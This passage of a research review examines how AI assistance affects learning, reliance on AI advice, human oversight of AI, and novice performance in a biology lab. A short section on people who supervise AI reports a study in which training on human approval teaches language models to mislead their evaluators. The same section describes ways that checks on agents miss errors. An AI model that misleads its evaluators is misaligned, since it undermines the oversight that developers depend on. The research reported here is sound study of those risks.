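| Practice, with AI where allowed | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam, without AI | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

During practice sessions, the ordinary chat raised scores by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. On the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chat scored 5.4 points (17%) lower than pupils who had never had AI. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 1.1 to 9.7 points, so the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 30%. The tutoring version changed exam scores by −0.4 points (−2.9 to 2.1). It avoided most of the harm but did not detectably improve what pupils could do alone, despite their gains in practice.

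The pre-registered analysis, a simple comparison of averages, puts the loss from the ordinary chat at 3.5 points, or about 11%. It also finds that pupils with the tutoring version scored 2.8 points higher on the exam than pupils with the ordinary chat (0.5 to 5.2, p = 0.019). That interval is probably too narrow, because it is about as wide as it would be if all exam results were independent, including those from the same pupil. The main analysis implies a larger gap of 5.0 points, which a rough calculation from the standard errors puts at about the 5% significance threshold or somewhat beyond it.

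Problems in running the trial are unlikely to explain the results. Three class sessions in the main sample were assigned the ordinary chat but went ahead without it, in one case because the laptops arrived late. Bastani and colleagues kept those pupils in their assigned arm, which preserves the randomisation, and excluding them barely changed the results. About 12% of pupils missed a typical session, and absence rates did not detectably differ between arms.

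Pupils who had used the ordinary chat did not notice the loss. After each exam, they rated their learning and exam performance about as highly as pupils without AI did. Those who had used the tutoring version rated their exam performance higher than pupils without AI did, although their scores were no higher. Their ratings of how much they had learned were not significantly higher.

### Why practice scores are misleading

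On the practice problems, students with the tutoring version did best, followed by those with the ordinary chat, who did clearly better than those with only textbooks and notes. On the exam, students with the tutoring version and those with no AI scored about the same, and those with the ordinary chat scored lowest. A school that relied on the practice results to choose between the ordinary chat and no AI would have picked the option that led to lower exam scores.

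Pupils scored higher in practice with the tutoring version than with the ordinary chat, which matched the order of how much they learned, but this was partly because GPT-4 often got the problems wrong. The researchers asked the ordinary chat for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it was right 51% of the time. The tutoring version had the correct solution in its prompt. In an analysis that accounts for these errors, the estimated practice gain on problems GPT-4 always solved was 36 points with the ordinary chat and 34 with the tutoring version. A more accurate model might therefore have removed the tutoring version's lead in practice, even if pupils still learned less from the ordinary chat.

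The researchers think pupils used the ordinary chat as a "crutch". Most asked it for the answer or pasted in the question, while pupils with the tutoring version more often asked for help or offered their own attempts, especially in later sessions. GPT-4's arithmetic mistakes lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning mistakes did. Pupils who read the solutions should have caught more of the arithmetic mistakes, so many were probably copying.

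GPT-4's wrong answers may also have taught pupils wrong methods. Bastani and colleagues found no significant evidence that its reasoning errors on a practice problem lowered scores on the matching exam problem. But the estimates are imprecise, and taken at face value they imply that GPT-4's errors of both kinds account for about 2 of the 5.4 points lost. Copying is the better-supported explanation, but errors may have contributed.

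### What the comparison identifies

The two AI versions used the same model and interface, so the difference in pupils' results came from the prompt. But the prompts differed in several ways. The tutoring prompt told GPT-4 to withhold answers, require pupils to show their own work and be encouraging, and it included correct solutions and covered common mistakes. This combination protected pupils from most of the loss, but the trial doesn't show which part of it did so.

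This matters because any developer can add an instruction to withhold answers, but only someone who knows the exercises in advance can supply a solution and a list of mistakes for each one. Two more arms would have separated the effects of these parts, one with an ordinary chat that had the correct solutions and one with a tutor that gave hints without them. If copying caused the harm, pupils using the ordinary chat with solutions would still do badly on the exam. Without the solutions, GPT-4 might give misleading hints about problems it couldn't solve.

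The result also comes from one school and one subject, and pupils took each exam straight after the practice. Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the team had tested one tool with "fairly simple prompt engineering" (*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, 2026). The lack of a gain over practising without AI is therefore weak evidence about what a better tutor could do.

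### Other trials of tutoring designs

*Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (Poulidis et al., 2025) compared two versions of a chess app that differed in one feature, in a trial with 216 chess club members. The members trained at home for 12 weeks, according to Glessmer's *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (2026). The project's *Research platform overview* says that the app gave everyone automatic tips at critical positions, and that one group could also ask it to reveal the best move.

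The group that could ask for moves improved by 30%, compared with 64% for the group that could not, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, so the option appears to have more than halved people's gains. Unlike the Turkish pupils, these players knew they were relying on the AI too much, INSEAD Knowledge reports, but they used it more and more anyway. Telling users that they rely too much on an AI may therefore not be enough to stop them.

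Designers can also change parts of a tutoring system other than the chatbot. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) reports a randomised trial of two ways to order practice problems in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. Nearly 800 pupils used the same AI tutor, which was designed not to give away answers. One group worked through a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard, and an algorithm chose the difficulty of the other group's problems to suit each pupil.

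Pupils with the personalised sequence did better, and those new to Python benefited most, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet. Pupils who already knew some Python did just as well with the fixed sequence. This trial also compared two designs, with no group that learned without AI. All the pupils were volunteers and may have been keener than a typical class. The Turkish, chess and Taipei trials share researchers, so replication by an independent team would be valuable.

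A trial in UK schools, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), randomised whether pupils on a mathematics platform received prewritten hints, help from a human tutor, or help from Google's LearnLM under human supervision. It did not compare two AI designs. LearnLM helped pupils correct their mistakes as well as human tutors did. The researchers measured only immediate results, and pupils did not keep one type of support throughout, so the trial cannot show whether the benefit lasted.

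### Programmers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar loss among adults, but they randomised only access to AI. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had a GPT-4o coding assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone had instructions, web search and 35 minutes to finish. The programmers then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

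The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67% (InfoQ, 2026). The effect was fairly large (d = 0.74, p = 0.010). The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which would be about 15 percentage points rather than 17. People with the assistant were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for it. Unlike the Turkish pupils, the programmers with AI reported learning less than those without it.

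The researchers watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant. Four people who had it write all their code averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, close to the group without AI. This suggests that an assistant that explains but does not write code might preserve learning. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may already have been better programmers. Testing the idea would require comparing an assistant that only explains with other designs.

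The instructions and payment may also have affected the result. Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee, which gave them little reason to learn more than the task required. Programmers who expect to use a library at work might ask for more explanations.

In the first pilot study, 35% of people in the arm without AI used it anyway, as did about 25% in a second pilot with stricter warnings. This would tend to hide any harm from AI, because people in both groups would have learned with it. The researchers then moved to a different recruitment platform, where they could check for AI use with screen recordings.

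### A conflicting result

Access to an ordinary chatbot does not always reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay in supervised sessions, with or without access to off-the-shelf AI tools that had no special tutoring prompt. Students with access scored higher on a test they took without AI straight afterwards, and a smaller gain remained a week later.

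The gains lasted among students who used AI as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them. As with the programmers, students chose how to use AI, so only the estimate of the overall gain is based on random assignment.

The type of task may explain the conflict. Contractor and Reyes found that AI shifted students' time from writing towards reading and searching for information, and their test measured knowledge of the topic. In the Turkish trial, AI could solve the problems for students, and the exam tested their ability to solve such problems themselves. If this explanation is right, the same chatbot could help people learn facts while preventing them from practising a skill. The trials also differed in the students' ages, the AI tools and the time available, so testing the explanation would require a trial that randomises both the task and access to AI.

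Other studies of access have also had mixed results. In a series of randomised trials with 1,222 people, Dumbalska, Bakker and Dubey (2026) found that AI assistance reduced persistence and later performance without AI. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, found in an experiment with 148 students that those given an AI tutor for mathematical proof did better on homework than those without access. But both AI versions in Turkey also improved the work pupils did with AI, so better homework is weak evidence of learning. Students who frequently used the proof tutor's feedback did better on the final exam, but they chose how often to use it.

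Reviews can therefore reach different conclusions depending on which outcomes they count. Brookings, a US think tank, found substantial learning gains across all the studies of AI tutoring platforms in its review. The Hechinger Report concluded that even tutors designed not to give away answers had not consistently produced better results than learning without AI.

Records of students' everyday studying suggest that the problem also occurs outside trials. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto's *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed ten years of data from ALEKS, an online learning platform owned by their employer, McGraw Hill. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' learning time fell by 26.9% on word problems, which a chatbot can easily answer. The study compared these with interactive graph problems, which are harder to hand to a chatbot. It did not randomise access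 to ChatGPT, so something else may have affected the two kinds of problem differently. Students could also have spent less time because they were studying more efficiently.

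## Interfaces that help or hinder people in catching AI errors

GPT-4 got about half of the Turkish practice problems wrong, and many pupils probably copied its answers anyway. Newer systems make fewer mistakes, but people still have to notice those that remain. Researchers have tried to help with interfaces that add explanations, sources or warnings, show how certain the AI is, or make people think before they see its advice.

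### Measuring appropriate reliance

Besides over-reliance, people can make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. Avoiding both mistakes is called appropriate reliance:

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is correct | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

To measure reliance on AI advice, researchers need to know what people would have answered without it. Someone who already agreed with the advice may not have relied on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore infers reliance only when a person's first answer differs from the advice.

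Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, use the same rule and calculate the ratio of the share of correct advice that people adopt to the share of wrong advice they adopt. Someone who adopts 60% of correct advice and 40% of wrong advice scores 1.5, and a score of 1 means that people follow the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong. If a warning halves both rates, to 30% and 20%, the ratio stays at 1.5. Over-reliance has fallen, but people are no better at telling good advice from bad.

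The ratio can also mislead, so readers need to see the adoption rates for both correct and wrong advice. Someone who adopts 10% of correct advice and 5% of wrong advice scores 2, while someone who adopts 60% and 40% scores 1.5. But if correct and wrong advice are equally common, the first person makes the right choice about whether to adopt it only 52.5% of the time, compared with 60% for the second.

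Some studies calculate over-reliance in a way that makes it look rare. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI support and reversed a correct judgement because of wrong advice in 38 of them. The paper reports this as an automation bias rate of about 7%, but the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right, so the experts may have followed a much larger share of the wrong advice.

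### When accuracy rises and error detection falls

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) analysed data from 199 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for paid online tasks. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

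Some people had no AI help. Others immediately saw an AI suggestion with an explanation, which gave each replacement's estimated carbohydrate reduction and similarity in flavour. The remaining designs, called cognitive forcing functions, encouraged people to think first by making them answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it or click a button to request it.

The table shows the results for finding the right ingredient as correct answers per 100 questions. The paper reports accuracy on all questions and on the 25 in every 100 where the AI was wrong. Subtraction gives the figures for the other 75.

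| Questions | No AI | Immediate advice | Designs that encourage thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 where the AI is right | 30 | 54 | 50 |
| 25 where the AI is wrong | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| All 100 | 42 | 56 | 57 |

Immediate advice raised the total from 42 to 56, but on the questions that the AI got wrong, people found the right ingredient only 2 times out of 25, compared with 12 when they worked alone. A developer who measured only overall accuracy would have missed this loss. Encouraging people to think first recovered about half of it without significantly changing the total.

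The researchers also separated over-reliance from people's own mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people chose its suggested ingredient 64% of the time with immediate advice and 48% with the thinking designs (p = 0.003). They made other mistakes about equally often either way. The three thinking designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show which one developers should use.

### Whether people disliked having to think

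Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, but the evidence for this is mixed. On five-point scales, people rated the thinking designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64), but not more mentally demanding. They trusted the thinking designs slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither of these two differences was significant.

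Most of the support for the trade-off comes from correlations. People who trusted or liked their system less did better when the AI was wrong. The design may not have caused this, because sceptical people may both give lower ratings and catch more errors. Later descriptions can overstate the result. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), for example, summarises the finding by saying that people often see the most effective designs as "frustrating, complex, or cumbersome".

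The thinking designs may also help some people more than others. On questions the AI got wrong, they raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. The gap appeared only on this harder measure, which required both the right ingredient and the best replacement. Both groups became better at finding the right ingredient.

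### Explanations from classifiers and language models

Everyone who saw advice in the meal experiment could also see an explanation, so the results do not show whether explanations caused the over-reliance. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared AI advice with and without explanations. Its 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, close to people's accuracy when they worked alone.

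One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw explanations, which highlighted influential words in reviews or gave a short argument for an answer to a logic question. On beer reviews, people averaged 82% accuracy alone, 89% with the recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the AI also explained its top choice. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any task.

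On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's top choice helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. On book reviews, explanations instead raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews themselves and received feedback after each answer, so they may have learned to ignore the AI. People's opinions of the AI were again a poor guide to how much explanations helped them. On beer reviews, 70% of people who saw explanations written by an expert found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the explanations did not make people significantly more accurate.

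Explanations can help people catch AI errors when they make the advice easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five earlier studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. For example, an explanation might let someone trace the AI's route through a maze, but a fluent paragraph about an unfamiliar fact gives them little to check.

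Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with the help of prepared model responses, half of which were wrong. They varied whether each response included an explanation and links to sources. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the model.

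| Response | Agreement when the model was right | Agreement when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement when the model was right and reduced it when the model was wrong, and the difference between these two changes was significant (p = 0.002). People were more likely to agree with wrong answers even without explanations because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of people in a pilot had answered correctly. Some participants would have given the model's wrong answer anyway, so the agreement figures overstate how much they relied on the model.

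Li and Aral, by contrast, found that links raised trust even when they were broken or invented. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the links were real and usually accurate, and 45 people wrote that they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with a source. However, participants clicked on a source only about a quarter of the time. Links probably help people who open them, if the sources are good, but also make the answer look more credible to people who don't.

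Kim and colleagues also found that people over-relied less when an explanation contradicted itself. One response included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures that put the share at about half. But only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers did not assign contradictions at random, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

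### Warnings and displays of uncertainty

Bo, Wan and Anderson ran a randomised experiment with 400 people that compared GPT-4o's ordinary advice with three modified versions. One added a standing reminder to verify the information. Another highlighted words to which the model had given a low probability. The third removed the final answer but kept the reasoning, so people had to work out the recommendation. Participants answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice.

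The designs reduced over-reliance in several comparisons but generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio of correct to wrong advice that people adopted, and only on the LSAT questions. That result could be due to chance, because the study tested three designs on two tasks and defined reliance on the estimates in several ways. The researchers also suspect that people would learn to ignore a reminder that never changes.

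None of the designs significantly changed accuracy. Across all groups, people got 36.0% of the LSAT answers right alone and 46.1% with advice. They would have reached 62.1% if, whenever either their own answer or the advice was right, they had chosen it. People were also poor judges of their own choices. In some conditions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made the right decision.

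Highlighting unlikely words is a crude way to show uncertainty, because a word can be improbable just because the model could have phrased the sentence differently. A single confidence figure for the whole answer may be easier to use. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that people's reliance improved significantly after they were shown the AI's confidence levels, but not after they were shown textual or visual explanations. However, a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in another is weak evidence that the groups differ.

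A developer can also withhold the AI's advice when the AI is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians. On cases where the AI was wrong, clinicians were right 62% of the time alone, 50% with its advice and 55% when uncertain predictions were withheld. Withholding advice brought false alarms back close to the level of clinicians working alone, but made clinicians miss more conditions. They may have taken the lack of advice as a sign that nothing was wrong.

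### Showing evidence without a verdict

Another approach is to give people evidence and leave the decision to them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked factual claims on which the model had low confidence. When the model was right, raters who saw only the evidence it had found, alongside search results, were more accurate than raters without its help (79.3% against 71.3%, p = 0.009). When it was wrong, they did no worse (64.0% against 61.5%). Fuller assistance helped more when the model was right but did more harm when it was wrong, so it did not raise accuracy overall.

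*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) studied people choosing which legal provision to cite in a report of illegal online content. When the AI was wrong, the odds of choosing correctly were about 11 times higher with "evaluative" assistance than with a conventional recommendation and explanation (95% confidence interval 4.35 to 27.65). Evaluative assistance usually means setting out the evidence for and against several options without recommending one. If 20% of people chose correctly with the conventional design, for example, about 73% would do so with evaluative assistance. This result covers only wrong advice, so a developer would also need to know how much less evaluative assistance helps people when the AI is right.

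In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw the model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Seeing both answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by a non-significant 5.3 points when it was wrong. They still adopted the model's wrong answers more often than not.

An assistant that cites its sources has also helped with a realistic task. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court filings met legal requirements, with or without an assistant that cited the relevant passages. With the assistant, accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher and people finished most checks faster. They could compare a cited address or date with the document in seconds, and explanations should be useful when they can be checked this easily. Because the trial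 only compared working with and without the assistant, it doesn't show how much of the gain, if any, came from the citations.

### Whether the person or the AI goes first

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors make better diagnoses with a specially prompted GPT-4 if they answer before seeing its advice, which requires them to form their own view. The final version, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, covers 70 US clinicians who worked through up to six written cases in an hour. In one arm, the AI gave its opinion first. In the other, clinicians first answered using ordinary resources such as medical databases, then gave the AI the case and their answers, which they could revise. In both arms, the AI could produce a summary comparing the clinician's opinion with its own.

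Clinicians scored an average of 85% with the AI first and 82% with the AI second, a difference of 3.0 points (−1.7 to 7.6) that was not statistically significant. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so a smaller but useful advantage for either order remains possible. Clinicians scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps with the AI first (1.1 to 16), but this was only one part of the overall score.

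The trial gives stronger evidence that access to the AI helped. Clinicians were randomly assigned to the two arms, and those in the AI-first arm averaged 85%, compared with 75% in the AI-second arm before they saw the AI's opinion. The rise from 75% to 82% within the AI-second arm is less reliable evidence, because some clinicians might have improved their answers just by looking at them again. After clinicians in this arm saw the AI's opinion, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

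The results are weak evidence of how well clinicians caught the AI's errors. The AI scored 87% on average by itself, so a clinician who followed it without question would have done well in either arm, and the researchers did not report scores separately for good and bad advice. At least 96% of clinicians in each arm said they enjoyed using the tool.

When the AI went second, the clinician's answers unexpectedly seem to have influenced its supposedly independent opinion, although it was instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's opinion included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases in the AI-second arm and 3% in the AI-first arm. A developer could probably avoid this influence by sending the model only the case and adding the clinician's answers after it has given its opinion.

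Some experts trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because they gave the predictions too little weight and misjudged how much the predictions overlapped with their own information. A design that encourages scepticism could make these experts less accurate.

### People who supervise AI systems

Developers rely on human judgement to test AI systems and, through ratings, to train them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training a language model on human approval can make evaluators less accurate at judging its answers.

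Later work offers a partial remedy. *RLHS* (2025) compared training models on immediate feedback with training them on feedback given after a simulation of what happened next, and found that the models trained with hindsight served users' real interests better. The method depends on a realistic simulation, which is easier to build for a shopping recommendation than for advice whose effects take years to appear.

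In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found that raters' judgements are less stable than training methods assume. Wu secretly swapped people's preferences between pieces of text, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. In a separate experiment, Wu corrupted the preference data used to train reward models. Between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be wrong before the training signal halved, but a standard accuracy measure barely changed, so a developer relying on it could miss the damage.

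People increasingly have to check the work of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human input. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how to display an agent's work. People who checked the work using a detailed list of the agent's steps missed small but important errors. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The added confidence may lead people to approve more bad work.

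People can also notice an AI's error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of these errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They revised their own ratings about as often when the AI was wrong (21%) as when it was right (17%). The similar rates suggest that the experts made little use of what they had noticed, although leaving a rating unchanged is sensible if it was already correct.

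### Artificial tasks and frequent errors

Most of these experiments lasted less than half an hour, and many used paid participants with little stake in the answers. They may accept bad advice because checking it is not worth their time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Several of these experiments offered bonuses for correct answers, which reduce this problem but don't reproduce a doctor's responsibility for a patient.

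*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified nine studies in which people deferred too much to the AI. Five of these used Mechanical Turk workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, while the four studies that found no such bias all used experts doing tasks from their own field. But the studies differed in many other ways, and expertise doesn't fully protect people, as the clinicians in the selective prediction study and the experts who missed planted errors in *EduPanel* show.

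Experiments also contain many more AI errors than most products would. The AI was wrong half the time in Kim and colleagues' experiment and a quarter of the time in Buçinca and colleagues'. Researchers need enough errors to measure how people respond, but *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one of its studies, they missed more than half when 10% of the items were targets. Someone who supervises an AI that errs once in a thousand decisions may therefore catch a much smaller share of its errors than participants in an experiment would.

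The AI's error rate can also change which design is best. In the meal experiment, encouraging people to think first led to 5 more correct answers on the 25 questions where the AI was wrong and 4 fewer on the 75 where it was right. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, these designs would gain 1 correct answer per 100 questions and lose about 5. They would be worth using only if accepting a wrong suggestion did at least five times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, which could easily be true of a cancer diagnosis but probably not of a meal plan. This calculation is rough, because the loss of 4 answers may be due to chance and people might check a more accurate AI less carefully.

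## Running a trial with laboratory novices and professional programmers

Many of the experiments on catching AI errors took less than half an hour and used tasks invented for the study. Two trials from 2025 gave people much harder work, one in a biology laboratory for eight weeks and the other on real software projects. Both are access comparisons, so they compared work done with AI to work done without it and did not vary the AI's design. But they show what a trial of long, difficult work requires and how it can still fail to give a clear answer.

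### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people with very little laboratory experience do practical biology. Language models now beat experts on many written biology tests, which has raised fears that they could help a novice make a dangerous virus. But written tests can't show whether a novice with a chatbot could do the physical work.

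The researchers, most of them from the nonprofit Active Site, recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mainly undergraduates. They held 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. Participants worked alone, using low-risk materials, on five tasks that represent stages in building a virus from a known genetic sequence. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet.

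The researchers took several precautions to keep people in the internet arm from using AI. The study supplied laptops and phones to both arms, and the internet arm's network blocked every known AI tool, including the AI summaries in search engines. The two arms worked in separate rooms, and nobody could use email or messaging apps to ask for help. In exit surveys, four people in the internet arm said they had occasionally used AI anyway, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

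Participants knew which arm they were in, but the people who judged their work did not. Two couriers collected samples under code names and mixed those from both arms before passing them on. On the second day, the researchers relaxed an entry requirement because too few people were meeting it. After the trial, they lowered the success threshold for one task, but they did not yet know who was in which arm, so they could not have chosen a threshold to favour either side.

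The AI was harder to keep constant. New models came out during the trial, and participants gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on day 28 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. The trial therefore measured the effect of the models these companies offered that summer, which is less specific than the effect of one model.

An ethics board and a biosafety committee approved the work. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that trained safety officers watched participants throughout. A separate advisory board, which included representatives of two funders, authorised publication. One of those funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies.

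In an essay for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, one of the trial's researchers puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. The work also took up four people's time for more than a year, and the researcher considers skilled staff harder to find than money. For comparison, the researcher estimates that LAB-Bench, a set of biology test questions for AI, cost $2.9 million.

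Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing, and attended an average of 37 sessions. Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, 13 from the AI arm and 12 from the internet arm. The main analysis kept them in their assigned arms and counted them as not having completed the work.

### An inconclusive result

The pre-registered main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). If two more people with AI had succeeded, the AI group would have had the higher completion rate.

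Based on pilot simulations, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete the core tasks. About 150 people would have given them 90% power to detect that difference. But the tasks were much harder than in the pilots, and far fewer people completed them than expected. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success from 6.6% to about 12%.

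The researchers later combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range.

This estimate does not establish that AI helped. An effect of 0.74 would mean that AI reduced a novice's chance of success by about a quarter, and under the model there is roughly a one-in-seven chance that AI makes no difference or makes success less likely. The researchers also chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew that the planned one had too few successes to be informative.

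The estimate also does not rule out a substantial benefit. The researchers designed the trial to detect a rise in the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, a 2.15-fold increase that is well inside the interval. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, a 2.25-fold increase that is also inside the interval. The result surprised many of them, but it contradicts their predicted success rates more clearly than their predicted ratio.

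Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". This is reasonable if "substantially" refers to percentage points. By a rough calculation from the main result, the effect of AI was between a loss of 10 points and a gain of 7, so the 15-point gain that forecasters expected is unlikely. But a doubling from 6% to 12% would fit the data. If many people attempted something dangerous, a doubling of even a small success rate would mean that twice as many succeeded.

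In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold effect in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Hong and colleagues' results make an effect that large unlikely for the models they tested, at least with novices who use them as the trial's participants did. Newer models, or people with more practice using them, could produce a different result.

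Some secondary results favour AI. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it (p = 0.059 in a one-sided test). People with AI also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent. Someone who gets stuck early also fails every later step in that task.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Everyone had received four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for it to analyse. The trial therefore measured what novices achieved with AI, which may be less than practised users could achieve.

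*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported a much more positive result from a trial with on-screen tasks. Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an odds ratio of 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87). The two trials differed in more than their settings, but the contrast suggests that a benefit on screen may not carry over to the laboratory.

### Randomising tasks instead of people

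The laboratory trial needed 153 people because each person belonged to one arm. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a trial at METR, randomised tasks instead of people, so it could run with only 16 participants. All were experienced programmers who had contributed to their large open-source projects for an average of five years.

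Each programmer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed for each task. The programmers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it disallowed. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

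Randomising tasks makes a small trial more precise because each programmer works under both conditions. If the researchers had instead put eight programmers in each arm, one unusually fast person could have changed the result. The tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, but the researchers could adjust for this using the forecasts the programmers had made before the coin flip.

Defining the tasks in advance also matters. Earlier studies of programmers often counted lines of code or completed pieces of work, but AI may lead people to write longer code or split a job into smaller pieces, which would raise these counts even if they got no more done. Becker and colleagues instead measured how long programmers took to finish tasks whose purpose was already fixed.

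When tasks are randomised instead of people, what a programmer learns from AI on one task may help with the next, which would make the conditions look more alike. This method also can't measure effects that build up in a person, such as attachment to a chatbot or the loss of a skill, because the same person experiences both conditions. The 246 tasks came from only 16 people, so the results are weak evidence of how much the effect varies among programmers in general.

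### Expected and measured speed

Before starting, the programmers forecast that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had saved them 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (interval 2% to 39%). Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

The programmers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they misjudged how AI affected their speed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

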